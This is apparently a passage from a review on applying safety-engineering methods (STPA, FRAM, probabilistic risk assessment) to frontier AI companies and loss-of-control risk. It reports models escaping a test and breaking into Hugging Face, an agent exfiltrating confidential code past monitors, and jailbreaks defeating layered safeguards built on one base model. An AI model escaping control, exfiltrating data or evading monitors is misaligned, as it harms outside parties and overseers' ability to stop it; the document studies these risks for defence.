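*Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which Sofia Guerra and Khlaaf wrote for AI Now, extends the criticism to nuclear power, the industry where Starr worked. Guerra, a Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering, and Khlaaf argue that the AI industry's demand for electricity is weakening the safety thresholds that nuclear engineers established. AI companies want another 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028. A large conventional reactor supplies at most about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so the companies have a strong interest in faster approval.

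Two principles are under particular pressure: the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to its size, and the requirement that operators keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Guerra and Khlaaf cite a White House order of May 2025 on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and say that officials are reconsidering both principles without well-tested replacements. The order is good evidence of political pressure on the regulator, but it is harder to tell how much of that pressure comes from AI companies, since governments have other reasons to want reactors sooner.

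Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise plans by Microsoft, Westinghouse and others to draft licensing documents with language models. They argue that licensing is meant to make people understand the plant, compare possible designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. A model can produce the document without anybody having done that work. This is a serious objection to treating safety cases as paperwork, as Anthropic seemed to do in its job advertisement for a documentation specialist.

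Guerra and Khlaaf go too far when they say that AI cannot support these aims at all. An engineer who checks a draft against the design and rewrites the weak parts is still reasoning about the plant. They also warn that the smallest mistake in licensing could have catastrophic consequences. That is possible, but nuclear plants have several independent barriers, as they describe, so that one mistake is unlikely to be enough to cause a catastrophe.

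### Which charges the companies' documents support

The criticism of AI companies' vocabulary is largely right for the documents that Khlaaf and Myers West quote, which date from 2023 to 2025. DeepMind uses terms differently from safety engineers, and the company policies they quote contain the claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without giving a way to measure a catastrophe.

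Companies have since become more specific about harm. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Politico report that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in the US Congress in October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Politico noted that the bill's language mirrors California's AI laws.

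The figures address part of the criticism by setting how severe the harm must be. But "foreseeable" and "imminent" do not specify how likely it must be, whereas the FAA's table gives a permitted frequency for each class of failure. The bill also covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls. Khlaaf told *Nature* in September 2026 that she worried more about AI's "low reliability and accuracy rates" in life-or-death settings, according to the AI Now Institute. The bill would not cover a hospital AI system whose wrong advice killed patients one at a time.

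The companies' own conduct supports the charge about accountability most clearly. CFG, a European think tank, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. A commentary in Fortune (2026) observed that each AI company sets its own thresholds and decides how much to disclose about them. An AI company can also withdraw a threshold when it becomes inconvenient, which an aircraft manufacturer could not do with the FAA's limits. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors pressed ahead.

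In September 2026 OpenAI said that the largest AI companies were creating a standards body, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). A week later Khlaaf argued in *Nature* that the companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as firms in aviation and banking do. A shared standard might stop companies from undercutting one another, but the industry would still decide how much risk the public should bear.

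The documents give much less support to the claim that AI companies use talk of existential risk to speed up military adoption. The companies did seek military work. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and by 2025 both it and Anthropic had Defense Department contracts worth $200 million, the AI Now Institute notes. Some executives also invoke competition with China. But many of the people who worry most about extinction, including those at MIRI, want to stop the development of more powerful AI, which is unlikely to help sell it to the armed forces.

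### Risks without an accident record

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Khlaaf told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped them well before they reached Hugging Face's data. Other evidence supports her. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that researchers described the attack as noisy, old-school and stoppable. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have reacted faster to some early signs of unauthorised behaviour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). It planned to take its findings to its own safety committees, which also fits Khlaaf's complaint about accountability.

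But ordinary security engineering protects against threats that somebody has thought to include. The hazard here was that a model under test would attack an outside company without an employee directing it. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, writes that AI safety advocates had long worried about this kind of escape, and that the models used an exploit nobody had seen before. The new exploit also counts against Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that such models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, thought the break-in had been only a matter of time and saw a blind spot in AI policy (*The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*). Khlaaf may well be right about the remedy, but some of the people whose fears she considers speculative had identified the hazard.

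The best reply to her criticism is that AI developers release new models much faster than a society can agree on tolerable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that such agreement can take years or decades. If a model could cause a disaster that has never happened before, it would have no limit until a threshold was agreed, and there would be no accident record to base one on until the disaster had happened. A company's own rough threshold is then better than none. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) raises a related objection, that defining the field as a branch of safety engineering would exclude other work that also prevents harm.

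Khlaaf told CNN in September 2026 that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and the *Nature* article quotes her calling extinction warnings "fear-mongering". It is fair to ask that of someone who predicts extinction. But hazard analysis has a lower standard for including a hazard, because engineers have to consider events that have never occurred, as the FAA does when it limits catastrophic failures.

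The Codex team did the same with its weapons hazard. It had no accident to point to, but it stated what the model would have to be able to do, tested whether Codex could do it, and called for more tests as the model changed. Developers can treat an AI system's escape from human control the same way, starting before any legislature has acted. Khlaaf's case for public thresholds is strongest when a test shows that a model has become capable enough to pose the hazard and the company has to decide whether to stop.

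## Hazard analysis by control loops (STPA) applied to AI companies

A company can wrongly release or withhold a model even when every test of the model is accurate. Managers may rely on safeguards that engineers built for a weaker model, or receive the test results only after the launch. The Codex hazard analysis concentrated on what the model and its users might do. STPA, the control-loop method that Simon Mylius applied to frontier AI, also includes the company's own decisions in the system being analyzed for hazards.

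### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson based STPA on her theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In older methods, engineers divide a system into parts, estimate how each part could fail, and combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that this assumption was close enough to true for electromechanical machines but often fails for systems full of software.

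One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs would produce a false signal, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The programmers had also set this part of the software to start running early, to spread the load on the processor. The sensors, software and engines all worked as specified, but the software registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

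Leveson describes accidents like this as failures of control. A controller is a person, team or program that gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. Every controller relies on a picture of the process, which engineers call its process model. If that picture is wrong, a command that seems right can be disastrous. Broken parts still matter in this theory because a dead sensor, for example, can cut off feedback. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved both a broken part and wrong assumptions about the pilots.

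Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed the method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Finding more causes is also only better if the extra ones are worth acting on.

### The four steps, applied to a release decision

Suppose a committee at an AI company has to decide whether to release a new model. An analyst using STPA would begin with the losses, which are the outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. One loss would be someone using the model to injure people.

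The analyst then looks for hazards, which in STPA are always states of the whole system. For this decision, one hazard is that the public has access to a model whose dangerous abilities exceed its safeguards. The company could be in that state for months before anyone is hurt, which gives it time to notice and respond. The analyst reverses the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the public must not have access to such a model. A second constraint requires the company to detect the problem and restrict the model if the first constraint fails.

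The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. The release committee commands a deployment team, which makes the model available. Testers tell the committee what the model can do, and the deployment team tells it which safeguards are running. The board oversees the committee, and a regulator may oversee the company. The diagram alone can expose a problem. For example, if it shows no information reaching the committee after the launch, the people who approved the model will not learn how it behaves in use.

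In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could create a hazard. The hazardous cases the analyst finds are called unsafe control actions.

| What goes wrong with the approval | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The committee holds back a corrected model, so the public keeps using the faulty one |
| It creates a hazard | The committee approves a model whose safeguards do not cover its abilities |
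| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The committee approves the model before the testers have finished |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The approval stays in force after engineers give the model new tools |

The first row is easy to overlook because refusing a release looks like the cautious choice.

The last step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. In the second row, for example, the committee might have accurate test results and still approve the model because it assumes that the previous model's safeguards will carry over, or because a competitor has just launched. The feedback could also be misleading if the testers' report is accurate but covers an earlier version of the model.

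A sound decision can lead to the same hazard, so the analyst also traces what happens after the committee issues a command. The committee might approve the model for a few trusted customers, but the deployment team might release it to everyone by mistake. Or the team might follow the command exactly, but customers might then connect the model to tools that nobody tested.

Each scenario suggests a requirement. The testers should examine the version the company will ship, the deployment team should confirm who has access, and the approval should lapse when the model gets new tools. None of these requirements is technically difficult, but the procedure is meant to make somebody think of them before the launch.

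### Two studies of loss of control

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius worked from another group's published sketch of a safety case for "AI control". AI researchers use this term for safeguards that would prevent an AI system from causing harm even if it were trying to, whereas "control" in STPA covers any command or constraint.

The scenario is a company that uses an AI agent, which may or may not be trustworthy, to run research experiments on its own confidential code. The threat is that the agent sends the code to outsiders. Mylius listed 14 people, teams and components, six losses and 18 hazards. He then traced four unsafe control actions to one loss scenario each. He chose them to show a range of causes and did not claim they were the worst.

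In the best of the four scenarios, the team running the safeguards detects that the agent is trying to send data out, but delays shutting it down because the research is urgent. Mylius suggests several causes: the team believes that closer monitoring will be enough while the agent finishes its task, the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and the people making the decision underestimate the damage a leak would do. Testing the monitoring software would reveal none of these causes, because the software worked as intended. In another, more technical scenario, the system issues a safety command and nobody checks that it took effect.

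Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This is plausible, but his study is weak evidence for it. He compared his results with a safety case that was not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team spent the same time analysing the scenario without STPA. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

Mylius's criticism of the companies is better supported. In their safety frameworks, they mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify risks, but described no systematic procedure. Without one, outsiders have little basis for judging what the companies might have missed. Mylius recommends that a developer assign one or two people to analyse a single threat, compare their findings with the hazards it already knew about, and record the cost. No frontier developer seems to have published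 such a trial on its own models.

Steve Barrett and four colleagues took a more general approach in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, published in December 2025. They wanted to give people who run AI systems a list of prompts for the later steps of STPA. To keep this manageable, they studied only the everyday operation of one simple loop, in which people supervise a system that contains an AI. They left out training, groups of AI agents and the regulators above the company.

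Barrett and colleagues described 16 loss scenarios. Five come from how the supervisors make decisions, six from wrong beliefs about the AI, four from the AI system itself and one from the channel between the AI and its supervisors. In one scenario, an organisation depends so heavily on an AI system that its managers will not switch it off even when they know they should. In another, a government relaxes a safety rule because there have been no accidents, though it may just have been lucky. Like Leveson, Barrett and colleagues expect controls to decay gradually until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. They recommend regular audits, and a review whenever the system changes.

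They tried out the list on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag bomb plots. In one scenario, the agent starts to rely on signs of a plot that work better than the terms its supervisors listed as suspicious. The supervisors find unflagged messages containing those terms and order the agent to go back to relying on the terms, so it misses more plots. The supervisors had accurate samples but misinterpreted them.

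Barrett and colleagues found the list straightforward to apply, though they had written both the list and the case. They did not compare it with other methods, and they left open whether it would work for AI far more capable than people.

### A coding agent and its developer

The most detailed of these studies, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026), considers an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The researchers chose methods that do not require probabilities, partly because there is no record of catastrophic losses of control from which to estimate them.

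They had no access to a real company, so they based a generic developer on the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on Californian and European law. They assumed it already had reasonable protections, such as human review of the agent's code, and looked for the hazards that would remain. They used three methods, and each produced a different kind of finding.

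#### Responsibilities that outsiders cannot verify

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a general description. Analysts check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate. They normally start from a "concept of operations", a document describing how the system is meant to be run. AI companies do not publish one, so the researchers wrote one from the public sources.

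They identified 21 control relationships and about 50 questions about their completeness or consistency. The sources were fairly detailed about technical protections, such as limits on what an agent can access, and much thinner about who is in charge of them. For four actions the researchers found nobody named as responsible:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
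- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and summarising it each quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's law on frontier AI requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so outsiders could reasonably expect to find out who does them. Carlucci and colleagues add that the companies may have people in these roles without disclosing it, so the finding is about what a regulator or a member of the public can verify.

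The researchers also report that the sources name an executive who can approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but no counterpart who can cut its use back. Their own table gives the same executive a general power to restrict deployment, so the gap is limited to the authority to pull back a model already in use. That authority would matter most in an emergency.

#### Intervention that comes too late

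For the STPA part, the researchers modelled three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent, which acts on the company's code. They defined six losses, eight hazards and seven control actions, and listed 22 ways those actions could be unsafe. A language model then generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a separate instance of the model grouped them into 35 types. These types are more useful than the total of 250, which mostly reflects how easily a language model produces scenarios.

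Several types concern delay. The safety team may correctly decide to stop an agent but give the order after the damage is done, because the approval procedure was slow or the warning sat in a queue. The same can happen when people review an agent's work only after it has finished. The researchers propose that, for any action that affects safety, the company must be able to detect a problem and intervene faster than the agent can act. If it cannot, it should slow the agent down.

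Other types are familiar from accident reports: each team assumes another is watching, staff see so many harmless warnings that they stop reacting to serious ones, or somebody knows the safe action but would suffer personally for taking it. Evaluating the model alone would not reveal any of these.

#### Safeguards that drift

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, is for accidents that develop out of normal work, which can happen without any control failing outright. Analysts describe the main activities in a system and how the output of each affects the others. They then consider what would happen if several activities varied in the same direction at once, each within its acceptable range.

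Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, including writing software with the agent, reviewing its code and setting the company's policies. The most important of the four patterns they found is gradual drift. The same policies govern the developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitoring. Over several months, the people who maintain these policies grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they make all of them under the same pressure to work faster, so the safeguards weaken together and a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the rest. This would be a slow form of what engineers call common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once.

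A second pattern occurs suddenly, when the company replaces the model with a more capable one but its safeguards still fit the old one. The remaining two patterns concern code review. As the agent writes more of the company's code, its work becomes part of the standard people use to judge new code. Reviewers also tend to read the agent's explanation along with the code, so they check whether the two match when they should be judging the code independently.

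The researchers discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the protections they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance. It is a good sign that they did not keep everything the method produced.

However, relying on public documents weakens FRAM more than the other methods. Its users are supposed to observe how people actually work, and drift is the difference between that and how published policies say they should work. The study therefore gives good reasons to look for drift at AI companies but no evidence that it is happening. Finding out would require records over time, such as the number and age of exceptions to the access rules, or the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. FRAM also assumes that every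 person and component in the system is trying to do the job properly, so it does not cover an AI that deliberately works against its safeguards.

### What people inside the companies said

Some evidence comes from inside technology companies, although it is older and concerns different risks. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer introduced them to STPA and to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method in which engineers list the ways each part or step can fail and score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection. Each introduction took about five minutes and used an example from outside machine learning. None of the interviewees was an expert in safety engineering, so their views of the two methods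 were first impressions.

The interviewees liked the structure both methods offered. Many appreciated that STPA starts from the people who could be harmed. They were less confident that their employers would use it. Companies reward researchers for publishing and product teams for launching, and a long analysis delays both. One product manager thought a company would need to "hire an entirely new type of person". Some also asked how either method could work on a model with no defined application, the difficulty Bloomfield and Rushby raised about general-purpose models.

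STPA partly avoids that difficulty, because an analyst who cannot list everything customers will do with a model can still list the decisions its developer makes about it. The interviewees recognised this and suggested that a control structure could describe either the company's internal processes or people's interactions with the product. Analysing the internal processes may show that nobody at the company would hear how the model behaved in a hospital, although it would not predict that behaviour.

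In the interviews, one product manager could not say whether researchers or product managers were responsible for checking a dataset that several products used in testing. An ethics analyst said that the team assessing a component might have no power to act on its findings. Responsibility was therefore unclear inside at least some companies in 2022, so the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found in the public record do not only reflect what companies chose to publish. A research scientist added that it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which is the second step of STPA and may be the one companies most need.

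### Google's experience

Google provides the best evidence that a large software company can use STPA. In a pilot that Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas described in 2021, two engineers working part-time for five months analysed the reliability of a Google service. According to figures that Mylius quotes, they found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The evidence is limited because the judgement about prevention was made with hindsight, when it is easier to match a defect to an outage, and because Thomas helped write the STPA handbook.

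Google later adopted the method more widely. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) uses a 2021 outage to explain why. Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources, and an automatic program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. Google's system delayed such reductions for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it did not notify anybody. The reduction took effect and caused a significant outage.

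The program had calculated the quota correctly from the number it received. Google's engineers had paid much more attention to that calculation than to the source of the number. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say they repeatedly see engineers understand the path that carries commands better than the path that brings back information. An AI company could make the same mistake if it debated its rules for approving a model at length but never checked that the test results came from the version it was about to ship.

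Each analysis takes engineers some weeks, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google has found hundreds of scenarios this way and dealt with them before they caused an outage. Google has developed its own training course because it needs more people who can do the work. In March 2026, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, two of whom work at Google, taught the method with exercises on software outages (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026). In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, one engineer says they were "an STPA hater" before changing their mind.

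Busy engineers would probably have dropped STPA by now if it were useless. But Google has not published a comparison of outages before and after it adopted STPA, or of STPA with other uses of the same time. None of the three AI studies shows that the method reduced incidents, since none took place inside a working company. Unlike the AI researchers, Google's reliability engineers could inspect the real systems, ask the people who ran them, and fix what they found.

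### Different analysts, different hazards

STPA's results depend on who applies it. The analyst decides which losses count, where the system ends and what qualifies as a controller. Carlucci and colleagues accept that another team with the same sources would plausibly have identified different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, whose purpose is to let others inspect the judgements behind a result. That defence is fair if others do inspect them. But Sean Fillingham co-wrote both the December 2025 study and the June 2026 one, and both teams consulted Mylius, so agreement among the three studies is weaker support than agreement among three independent analyses would be.

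Using language models could make the analysis cheaper without making it more independent. Mylius argues that STPA's small, well-defined steps are easier to hand to a model than an open-ended search for risks. Carlucci and colleagues used a model this way, and warn that it can skew which scenarios people consider. One of their eight hazards is that an AI system influences the criteria people use to evaluate its safety. A company that asked its newest model to list the hazards of releasing that model would create this hazard.

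Harel (2026) makes a more basic objection, that STPA assumes engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios while designing a system. This is a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or released it. STPA users are meant to repeat the analysis as the system changes, but a busy company needs something to make it do so, such as an approval that lapses whenever the model gains new tools or abilities.

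A developer could test STPA fairly cheaply. Two teams, one using STPA and one not, could analyse the same release process separately and seal their lists of scenarios. After a year, the company could check which incidents and near misses each team had foreseen, and how many of the other scenarios had been worth preventing.

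## Probabilistic risk assessment, from nuclear plants to AI

STPA produces a list of scenarios but no estimate of how often each will happen. A company that has found 35 types of scenario and can address only ten needs a way to choose among them. One way is probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how often accidents will happen by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to them. Nuclear regulators have used it for decades, and several groups are now trying to adapt it to AI.

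### Event trees, fault trees and the risk matrix

An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe in a reactor, and works forward. It branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works, such as whether the emergency pumps start or the containment building holds. Every path ends in an outcome, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along the path to find how likely that outcome is. Each probability must account for what has already happened on the path, because a pump that normally starts 99 times in 100 may start much less often in a flooded building.

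A fault tree works backward from one unwanted event, such as the emergency pumps delivering no water. The analyst asks what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and joins them with logic gates. An AND gate means all the causes must occur together, as when the main pump and its backup both fail. An OR gate means any one is enough, such as a loss of power or a closed valve. If the causes are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, when they are small, roughly add at an OR gate. Engineers often use fault trees to calculate the branch probabilities in an event tree. A fault tree also shows any single failure that could cause the unwanted event by itself.

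The Codex table that set severity against probability is a risk matrix. Engineers usually sort likelihood into tenfold bands, because they seldom know it more precisely. The matrix lets them rank hundreds of risks quickly, but it does not add them up, so a plant could have fifty hazards in acceptable cells and still be too dangerous overall.

### How nuclear regulators came to use the method

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of event and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. Before the study, regulators had mostly asked whether a plant could survive a fixed list of accidents, without calculating how likely each one was. Rasmussen's team estimated that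 a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The United States had about 70 reactors by the end of the decade, which implied one meltdown in the country roughly every 300 years.

In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

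The Three Mile Island accident made the estimate of one meltdown in 300 years look optimistic, although a single event cannot disprove an estimated frequency. But it also improved the reputation of probabilistic risk assessment. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks designers had focused on, and the accident was a small leak that operators made worse. Both major investigations of it recommended that the NRC use probabilistic methods more. In 1988 the NRC asked utilities to search every plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used probabilistic risk assessment. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using the method throughout its work, alongside the older requirements for backups and safety margins.

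### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Suppose that an event that could cause an accident happens at a plant once a year, and that each of three safeguards fails to stop it 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so the plant would have an average of one accident in a million years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a flood or a mistake that the same maintenance crew makes on each of them. Each safeguard still fails 1 time in 100, so testing them separately would reveal no difference. But the shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The other failures coincide less than once in a million times, which hardly affects the total, so the plant would now have an accident about once in a thousand years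 on average.

| Safeguards | Years between accidents if failures are independent | Years between accidents if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each failing 1 time in 100 | 10,000 | About 925 |
| Three, each failing 1 time in 100 | 1 million | About 1,000 |
| Four, each failing 1 time in 100 | 100 million | About 1,000 |
| Three, each failing 1 time in 1,000 | 1 billion | About 10,000 |

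When safeguards can fail from a shared cause, a third safeguard adds very little protection and a fourth adds almost nothing. Reducing shared-cause failures from a tenth of all failures to a hundredth would help as much as making every safeguard ten times more reliable.

AI developers have good reason to worry about this. A company might train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, use a second model to screen the requests, and use a third to check the answers. Building all three from the same base model is convenient, but a disguised request that fools one may then fool the others for the same reason. Models from different companies can also share weaknesses if their developers used similar data or training methods. Unlike a flood that disables three pumps at once, a human attacker deliberately searches for shared weaknesses, and an AI system working against its safeguards might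 do the same.

A developer could test for shared weaknesses by collecting 100 attacks that get past the first safeguard and trying them on the other two. If the safeguards in the example were independent, it would be surprising for even one of the 100 to beat both. If a tenth of failures had a common cause, about ten would beat both. The test covers only the kinds of attack that the testers think of, but it is much easier than trying to observe a one-in-a-million failure directly.

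The same problem affects estimates of how much AI could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, write that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so several steps of an attack become easier at once. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, since ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be related.

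### Tenfold bands for AI risks

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research group, proposed a version of the method for general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They argue that engineers can divide a power grid into generators and transformers with known failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network that way. They therefore start from a system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could harm.

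The assessors take these one at a time, imagine each at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, and ask what harm would become possible. They include harm the system could do by making mistakes and by performing a task well. They then trace the steps between the system and the harm, working forward as in an event tree and backward as in a fault tree.

Assessors estimate the probabilities using their own judgement, supported by whatever evidence they have. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, the assessors would use that as partial evidence for one step in a misuse scenario. They would still have to estimate how many people would try and what those people could do with the answers.

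Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands to avoid false precision. Most of their likelihood levels cover a tenfold range. Their six severity levels start at one death or $10 million in damage and end at more than 500 million deaths. A matrix converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. The summary for each part of the system reports the worst scenario, because averaging could hide it. When the assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-supported estimate.

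The third severity level in this matrix runs from 700 deaths to 40,000, and each cell also spans a range of likelihoods, so two scenarios in the same cell could differ more than 500-fold in expected deaths. The likelihood scale also has no band between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, so a probability of one in a billion fits nowhere. These bands may be good enough for deciding which scenario to study next, but they are too coarse to show whether a modest safeguard has worked.

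Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They accept that other assessors might not get the same results, and that estimates of events that have never happened are hard to validate. When they published, their tool was an early spreadsheet in initial user testing.

### SaferAI's estimates of cyberattack damage

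SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to produce more specific numbers. Its method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), estimates the yearly damage from one kind of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The researchers first estimate these quantities without AI, from incident reports and past frequencies, and then estimate how AI would change them.

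Nobody has measured most of those changes, so the researchers ask experts. They show an expert a task from a hacking benchmark and ask what each quantity would be if criminals had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

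Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because it could require 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

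The researchers could compare the simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The human estimates had problems too, since one expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability and another apparently ignored the starting figure.

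The AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in the attackers' way. The simulated experts also often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average, so at least part of the apparent benefit came from how the model answered. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

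Even the damage without AI is uncertain. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use SaferAI's approach to compare AI companies' safety limits. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. They chose most of the other inputs for illustration. When they tried the method on biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number.

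### A refinery engineer's standards

The former refinery engineer's essay for MIRI compares the risks of AI with those that other industries accept. In a well-run American refinery, the highest risk that managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. This is about the same as an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, but everyone involved knows the danger and chooses to take part. The actual failure rate of crewed launches has been closer to 1 in 100.

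Refineries accept less risk of larger disasters. They might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death on the site, but not the same chance of poisoning a nearby city. For risks of that size, assessors carry out longer studies and require several layers of protection. If managers cannot reduce an unacceptable risk, even temporarily, they may have to shut down the plant. The engineer admits that companies try everything to avoid a shutdown, often including motivated reasoning.

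For AI, the engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome and, for its probability, uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording. The engineer compares this with the limit set by Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who reportedly decided to quit if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. The lower survey figure is more than 16,000 times that limit. The engineer concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would stop work immediately.

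Neither number in this comparison came from a risk assessment. The survey recorded opinions about the whole field over an unspecified period, while the refinery figures are yearly risks from particular hazards. The engineer acknowledges this, and also that the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. The Compton figure is doubtful too, since it comes from an interview published in 1959, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, later disputed that account. Still, dividing the estimate for AI by a thousand would leave it well above Compton's limit.

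The essay's distinction between evident and hidden failures is useful whatever the probability of extinction. An evident failure is noticeable in normal operation, like a flat tyre on a moving car. A hidden failure, like a flat spare tyre, goes unnoticed until somebody needs the part. In a refinery, a valve stuck open may seem harmless until operators have to cut off the fuel to a malfunctioning furnace.

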